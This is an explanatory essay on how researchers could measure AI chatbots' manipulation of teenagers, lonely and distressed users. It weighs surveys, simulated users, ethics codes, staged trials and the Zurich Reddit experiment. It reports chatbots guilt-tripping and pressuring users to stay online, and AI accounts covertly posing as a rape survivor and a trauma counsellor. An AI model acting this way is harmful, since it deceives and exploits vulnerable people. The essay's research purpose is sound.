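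The survey covers teenagers, whom the experiments exclude, but it measures whether they noticed pressure, and successful manipulation often goes unnoticed. Suppose a chatbot pressures 40% of its teenage users and half of those notice, so 20% report it. If the chatbot becomes subtler and only a quarter notice, reports fall to 10%, although it pressures just as many people. Anthropic's records suggest that users do miss manipulation, because those who seemed to have adopted a distorted belief gave their conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

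Some teenagers may also give joke answers. If 5% of users said yes to everything, the true figure for feeling manipulated would be about 19% instead of 23%. Figures for rarer experiences would fall proportionally more. About 13% of users reported the least common kinds of dangerous encouragement, and this would fall to about 8%.

Thirteen-year-olds reported several harms, including pressure to reveal secrets, more often than older teenagers did. They were about as likely as the others to have tried a chatbot, but they may have used it for longer, chosen riskier apps or been more likely to describe an awkward exchange as pressure. The survey therefore doesn't show that younger teenagers are more susceptible. It also included no adults, so it can't be used to calculate the ratio between teenagers and adults that a sensitivity factor requires.

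Even a simple percentage can be ambiguous. In one place the university's account gives 47.1% as the share of chatbot users who reported at least one harm, and in another as the share of all the teenagers surveyed. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, treats it as a share of users. If it were a share of all the teenagers, 78% of users would have reported a harm.

Surveys also disagree about how many teenagers turn to chatbots for support. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of American teenagers had got emotional support from a chatbot. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, 49% of chatbot users, or about 30% of all teenagers, gave emotional or mental-health support as a reason for using them. The two surveys may have asked about different kinds of chatbot or worded the question differently. Anyone weighting results by the size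 of this group has to decide which definition fits their conclusion.

A survey can narrow the bounds more if it asks what teenagers would choose without a chatbot. In the earlier example, knowing that half the excluded group would make the harmful choice anyway cut the range for all users from 30 points to 15. Researchers could describe two investment funds or two supplements to a sample of teenagers, without trying to persuade them, and ask which they prefer. The answers would be somewhat unreliable, since people don't always do what they say they would, but no teenager would have to be manipulated.

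### Posing as teenagers

Researchers can also pose as minors to learn how a chatbot responds to them. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with invented 13-year-olds who asked about subjects such as self-harm, extreme dieting and drugs. The group also sent 60 such prompts to the model repeatedly and classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful.

The 53% applies to prompts that the researchers chose because they were risky. The chance that an ordinary 13-year-old will receive such a reply depends on how often teenagers ask these questions, which the test didn't measure. The test mostly measured whether the model would give dangerous information when asked. A test for manipulation would have to check whether the model tried to change the child's mind or stop her from leaving.

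To find out whether a chatbot treats minors differently, researchers would need to send identical messages from a teenager's account and an adult's, much as Jiang and colleagues did with a single sentence about a customer's situation. If both accounts receive the same guilt-tripping reply, the chatbot is manipulative but isn't targeting children. The messages would also have to be convincing, and adult testers may be clumsy at imitating how a 13-year-old writes. Real children also often claim to be older.

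Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is using invented accounts too. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) announces regular research on social media and video services, using accounts with ages from 13 to 17 to observe what the services show them. Ofcom is also studying AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, and its *Research and data* page lists a collection on AI companions called *Artificial Intimacy*. A chatbot is harder to test than a video service, where an account can simply record what appears. A chatbot replies to whatever the tester writes, so two testers with different scripts may reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

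### Simulated users

A language model can simulate thousands of vulnerable people without putting anyone at risk. Researchers usually give it a profile, have it talk to the chatbot being tested, and count how often the chatbot uses manipulative tactics. For example, Williams and colleagues described some users as gullible in their profiles.

Akbulut and colleagues ran simulated conversations about public policy to compare them with their experiments on people. The table shows how many of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic.

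| The model's instructions | Simulated users | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Change the user's mind, using listed tactics | 64.5% | 30.3% |
| Change the user's mind, with no tactics listed | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Help the user decide | 1.9% | Not tested |

The simulation correctly showed that listing tactics makes the model more manipulative, but its rate of manipulative replies was more than twice as high as with real people. If each manipulative reply had the same effect, using the simulated rate to predict the model's influence would overestimate it by the same factor.

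Akbulut and colleagues think the gap probably arose because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. Simulations also allow more aggressive instructions, which may explain part of any such gap. The model that counted the tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. If simulated conversations contain more borderline replies, the model's errors could also affect the two columns differently.

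The team simulated four characters, who knew either a lot or a little about the subject and were either easy or hard to persuade. It told all four to take an interest in the arguments, reason them through and ask questions. None was lonely, frightened or too tired to argue, so even an accurate simulation of these four would not show how the model behaves with people in crisis.

Researchers could start building a better simulation of a vulnerable user from interviews or from conversations that people had agreed to share. These would show how a person in distress writes, including when she first mentions her situation and when she stops replying. The researchers could then ask clinicians to tell simulated messages from real ones. A good imitation may fool clinicians, so a second check should compare how the chatbot behaves with real and simulated users. If it uses manipulative tactics in 10%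 of its replies to real distressed users and 25% of its replies to simulated ones, the simulation isn't yet a good guide to how often it manipulates real users. Usage records could supply the real rate, so this check wouldn't require an experiment on anyone.

Checking whether a simulated person responds realistically to manipulation is much harder. Akbulut and colleagues instructed their easily persuaded characters to tend to accept the chatbot's advice. If such a character changed its mind, that would mainly show that the language model had followed its instructions. A researcher who wrote "you are lonely and trust this chatbot completely" would have the same problem. Leaving out the instruction doesn't solve it, because the model would then rely on patterns in its training data about lonely people, including stereotypes.

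Researchers could test the method on adults by simulating an experiment whose result they already know. If a simulation of the Google DeepMind finance experiments reproduced the share of people who switched funds after the chat and after the cards, and those results weren't in the model's training data, researchers could place some trust in it for similar adults making similar choices. It could still be wrong about fifteen-year-olds, and researchers could find out only by comparing it with data from real fifteen-year-olds.

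## Could the excluded groups be studied safely?

Researchers can collect data from real fifteen-year-olds only if an ethics committee approves the study. Medical ethics codes increasingly favour including vulnerable people in research. But those codes were written mainly with medicines in mind, and a study of a manipulative chatbot offers participants no treatment.

### The case for including them

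The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the best-known code of ethics for medical research, requires researchers to weigh the harms of excluding a vulnerable group with distinctive health needs against the harms of including it. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) says that excluding such people by default has left enormous gaps in medical knowledge.

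The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) published its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* in 2016. The guidelines require researchers to include children and adolescents unless there is a good scientific reason not to. In the past, many new products for diseases that also affect children came into use without any testing on children, and some children received treatments that didn't work or harmed them.

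The same argument applies to chatbots, which teenagers can use without a prescription. Keeping a fifteen-year-old out of an experiment doesn't protect her from a manipulative companion app, and it means nobody measures how the app affects her.

However, both codes cover health research, which arguably excludes an experiment on investment advice. The Declaration also requires that a vulnerable group stand to benefit from the findings, and says researchers should include the group only if they can't do the work with less vulnerable people or if leaving it out would worsen its disadvantages. A chatbot company could try to meet the first condition by stating in advance which protections it would add if teenagers proved more susceptible than adults. If the results wouldn't change what the company does, the teenagers would take a risk without any benefit to their group.

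### The case against

The Declaration allows only minimal risk and burden for people who can't legally consent and don't stand to benefit, such as children in a manipulation study. The CIOMS guidelines let an ethics committee approve slightly more risk if the study has compelling social value and researchers can't do it with adults. They don't require the child to have a disorder, as the American rules do, so a committee following CIOMS might approve a mild manipulation study of healthy teenagers that an American board would have to refuse.

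Deception can also wrong a person without harming her. PREPARED, a European research-ethics project, made this point when it asked the World Medical Association to keep the word "wronged" in the Declaration. A girl who learns that a friendly chatbot spent a month steering her for an experiment may have suffered no measurable harm, but she can still reasonably feel that the researchers used her.

Debriefing may not undo the effects. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false scores. The researchers then explained that the scores had nothing to do with performance, but students who had received high scores still rated their ability higher than those who had received low ones. A fuller debriefing, which also explained why such impressions persist, worked much better. A month of conversations is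 a much stronger influence than a single false score, so even a good debriefing might fail after a long study.

CIOMS requires sponsors to treat and compensate participants for harm they wouldn't have suffered outside the study. Suppose 12 of 100 people relapse into depression after manipulative chats and 8 of 100 after neutral ones. The manipulation probably caused about four of the twelve relapses. The sponsor could treat all twelve people, but nobody could tell which relapses the study had caused.

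A company also doesn't need an experiment before removing messages that plead with teenagers to stay on its app. This is a good reason not to test tactics that have no benefit for users, but a weaker reason not to test features such as warmth and memory, which may comfort some teenagers and make others easier to manipulate.

### Does it make sense to call a whole group vulnerable?

In 2004, Carol Levine and colleagues argued that so many groups were considered vulnerable in research ethics that the word covered almost everyone, and that the label stereotypes people and distracts from what makes a particular study dangerous. In 2009, the philosopher Florencia Luna proposed treating vulnerability as layers that depend on a person's circumstances. For example, a lonely widow may be in no special danger when a chatbot recommends a film, but in serious danger when it recommends an investment and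 she has nobody to ask.

One reply is that an ethics committee has to approve a study before it knows who will take part. The CIOMS guidelines acknowledge that committees can only require special protections for participants as a group, although researchers should also consider each person's situation. Considering each person is difficult on an anonymous survey platform, where researchers never meet the participants. An age limit is crude, but a committee can check that researchers enforce it, and it doesn't depend on the judgement of a team that wants to fill its sample.

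CIOMS rejects labelling whole classes of people as vulnerable, but accepts that some groups need special attention if there is evidence for it. It also counts greater susceptibility to deception as part of vulnerability. A committee may therefore exclude lonely people from manipulation research on the assumption that they are easy to deceive, which prevents anyone from testing that assumption.

Research on people in crisis often depends in practice on whether they can consent. Under the CIOMS guidelines, a psychiatric diagnosis doesn't by itself mean that someone can't consent, and the ability to do so may come and go. The guidelines suggest that people with recurring emergencies, such as seizures, could agree in advance to research during the next one. Similarly, someone with bipolar disorder could agree, while well, to let researchers study her chatbot use during her next episode. With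 that consent, observing her would be much easier to justify than manipulating her.

### What suicide research shows

Suicide researchers have long faced the fear that asking people about suicidal thoughts could cause or worsen them. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a survey of ethics committee members in which 65% worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

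The evidence on asking research participants about suicide is reassuring. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies of such questions and other suicide-related content. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards, by 0.13 standard deviations, and the fall was nearly twice as large among adolescents as among adults. Suicidal behaviour also became less likely, with an odds ratio of 0.71, which would lower a rate of 10% to about 7%.

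People may join these studies when they are at their worst and then improve anyway, so improvement over time doesn't show that the questions helped. Comparing people who were asked about suicide with people who weren't is more informative. Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier, in *What's the harm in asking?*, combined eight such studies and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress, but they want more high-quality trials before drawing a firm conclusion. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, also found no significant harm, although these reviews probably share some studies.

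Asking about suicidal thoughts repeatedly also seems safe on average. The National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes research in which repeated screening was not linked to harm in children aged 8 to 12. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, patients' suicidal thoughts eased slightly over the first two weeks of surveys and showed no clear trend over the next two.

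But a few of those patients gave negative feedback, and the researchers suspect that reactions vary from person to person. Some participants in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* also reported that repeated questions had made them feel worse. Participants weren't asked whether the questions had made them feel better, so the study could detect only harm.

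None of this shows that manipulation is safe. Someone who answers a question about suicide usually knows why the researcher is asking, and the question isn't meant to change her. A manipulation experiment gets a positive result only if it changes people, so the effect it measures may itself be a harm. A chatbot can also adapt to each person's fears over many conversations, whereas everyone who takes a survey gets the same questions.

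These studies still show that asking adult participants about their mental health is probably safe, so manipulation researchers could ask, and then separately analyse the distressed people who may already be in their samples. But a researcher who learns that a participant is suicidal can't assign that person to a manipulative chatbot, and would have to offer help and remove them from the experiment. A study that asks would therefore have to exclude suicidal people, whom it might otherwise have included without knowing.

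### Persuading people to do what is good for them

Researchers could avoid much of the risk by having the chatbot argue for something that benefits the participant. They could randomly assign teenagers and adults to a chatbot that argues for going to bed earlier or to one that chats about films. If, compared with the film chat, the argument moves teenagers 9 points and adults 6 points, the teenagers are 1.5 times as susceptible to this kind of persuasion.

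Researchers could use the ratio of teenagers' to adults' susceptibility to helpful persuasion to estimate how susceptible teenagers are to manipulation, but only if the ratio stays the same when the tactics and the goal change. A teenager may ignore a chatbot that sounds like her mother and give in to one that flatters her. Researchers could partly test this assumption on consenting adults by measuring how much more susceptible lonely adults are than other adults, both to helpful persuasion and to mild manipulation. If those two ratios differ widely, there is little reason to trust the one for teenagers.

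Trials of chatbots designed to help people can also recruit participants whom a manipulation study could not easily include. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial in which adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot for four weeks. The chatbot was intended to reduce their symptoms, so they had a good reason to take part.

A study could also have a chatbot use manipulative tactics for a good end, such as exaggerating how soon a smoker will fall ill. This would measure manipulation directly, and the smoker might quit. But it would still deceive him and bypass his reasoning, so an ethics board couldn't treat it as harmless.

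### Taking manipulation away from people who already face it

Some companion apps already use emotional pressure. Researchers could randomly assign heavy users to keep the current version or switch to one without the pressure. Nobody would face more manipulation than before, and those who switched might benefit. This makes the design easier to justify for minors than any study that adds manipulation.

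It measures the effect of removing manipulation, which equals the effect of adding it only if the effect is reversible. Suppose an app's guilt-tripping has made a man 10 points lonelier because he kept cancelling evenings with friends to stay online. If his friends welcome him back when the guilt-tripping stops, his loneliness falls by 10 points. If most of them have stopped inviting him, it may fall by only 3. In general,

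*R* = −*rA*

where *A* is the effect of adding the tactic, *R* is the effect of removing it and *r* is the share of the effect that disappears. In the example, *r* is 1 if his friends welcome him back and 0.3 if most of them don't. If *r* is between 0 and 1, the improvement after removal is a lower bound on the harm the tactic did. Removal can also cause distress of its own, as Replika users showed when they mourned their changed companions. This could make *r* negative for a while, so researchers would have to follow people long enough for the distress to pass.

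Some effects are easier to reverse than others, depending on the outcome. An app's hint that it has one more thing to say probably keeps people online only on the days they see it, so removing the hint should reveal most of its effect on time spent. But money lost by following bad investment advice doesn't come back when the advice stops, and a false belief may also remain.

The remaining heavy users may also differ from the full group that started using the app. People who hated the pressure may have left early, and so may people it harmed so badly that their families stepped in. The study would estimate the effect on those who stayed, which could be larger or smaller than the effect on new users.

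Keeping one group on the old version raises an ethical problem, because the researchers would be watching manipulation that the company could stop. One solution is to switch everyone to the new version over two months in random order. People waiting their turn would serve as the comparison group, and nobody would keep the old version permanently. This would limit the comparison to two months, so it could miss benefits that take longer to appear.

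### Raising exposure in stages

Drug researchers usually give a small dose to a few healthy adults before they increase the dose or include patients. A manipulation trial could start by testing a mild tactic on healthy adults in one short session. It could then add sessions, and include lonely or mildly depressed adults only if the earlier stages went well. CIOMS similarly recommends that research with no benefit to participants involve adults before children if the question concerns both.

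An independent monitoring board would see the results as they came in and could stop the trial. It would need criteria set in advance, such as a limit on how much more depression scores could rise in the manipulated group than in the control group. It could also stop the trial once the effect on beliefs was large enough to show that the company must act, since continuing would expose more people to manipulation without changing the decision.

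Small stages can miss rare harms. If none of 30 participants suffers serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 10%. If none of 300 does, it could be as high as about 1%, which would be far too high for suicide attempts. A board therefore can't treat a few uneventful stages as proof that the next one is safe.

This design estimates how the effect changes with the number of sessions, but only up to when the trial stops. Removing people who become distressed can also bias the result, because those who remain may be the least affected. Researchers can reduce this bias by continuing to survey people who leave and counting them in their original group, although they will have had fewer sessions than planned.

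### Observing use that would happen anyway

Researchers could also recruit people who already use companion apps, measure their loneliness and mood every week, and ask them to share their conversations. Unlike a company's anonymous records, such a study would show how the same person changes over months. It could estimate how much manipulation lonely users encounter and whether they become lonelier afterwards, but it couldn't show that the manipulation caused the change.

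A researcher who reads that a participant is planning suicide has to call for help, which changes the course of events that the study set out to observe. The study would then give poor estimates of what happens to people in the worst crises when nobody is watching.

### How Kirk and colleagues protected participants

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues shows what safeguards a long study can use. The UK AI Security Institute's research review process and an Oxford ethics committee both approved it. All participants were adults who gave informed consent. The methods section describes screening for attention and engagement, but not for mental health.

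During every conversation, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. They pressed it only for technical problems. Each week they received educational material related to their conversations, and at the end they received resources on relationships with AI and a full explanation of the research. Most participants (93.2%) agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

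These results suggest that a month with a friendly chatbot is acceptable to most adults, but the safeguards would be too weak for a study of manipulation. People who don't notice the manipulation won't press a button to report it, and they may enjoy the conversations. Small changes would also go unreported. For example, participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, although this may be because the debates helped.

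A study of lonely or depressed people would need to check for harm without waiting for participants to report it. Staff could review weekly mood scores, read conversations that a classifier had flagged, and phone anyone whose answers worried them. That contact might make participants less lonely, so the control group would need the same care. The trial would then estimate the effect of manipulation on people who have support, and the effect might be larger in people who have none.

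### The Reddit experiment

In April 2025, moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been secretly testing AI persuasion on its members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. Over several months, AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without saying they were AI, which broke the forum's rules. One posed as a rape survivor and another as a trauma counsellor. To tailor some comments, the researchers had a language model guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts.

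The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify the study. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters. They decided not to publish after the public outcry.

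The Reddit experiment was more realistic than most laboratory studies, because people argued about opinions they really held and didn't know they were in a study. But because they didn't know, they couldn't refuse, withdraw or report harm to the researchers. Reddit allows users from the age of 13, so some participants may have been minors, and others may have been in crisis. By contrast, participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had agreed to talk to an AI and could stop at any time.

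The breach of consent also did not produce an estimate for vulnerable people. The researchers had no reliable record of anyone's age, loneliness or mental health, and most exchanges were too short to provide evidence about long-term use. In a more ethical study, researchers could ask adult forum members to agree in advance that some replies over the next few months might come from an AI. Those who agreed would probably be warier than people who had no warning, but researchers could ask them about loneliness at the start.

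### What would remain impossible to test

No safeguard would make it acceptable to have a chatbot encourage suicidal people to harm themselves, or spend months turning a lonely teenager against her family. Stopping rules don't help when the first serious harm may be irreversible. Consent doesn't solve the problem either, because minors can't legally give it, someone in acute crisis may not be able to, and a detailed warning would change how people respond to the manipulation.

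Researchers can test milder tactics and smaller harms, but they can't check whether the results apply to severe ones. Suppose a staged trial finds effects of 4, 6 and 8 points as the tactics become harsher, and the board then stops it. The next stage's effect might be 10 points if the trend continued, 30 if people suddenly gave in, or zero if they recognised the manipulation and disengaged.
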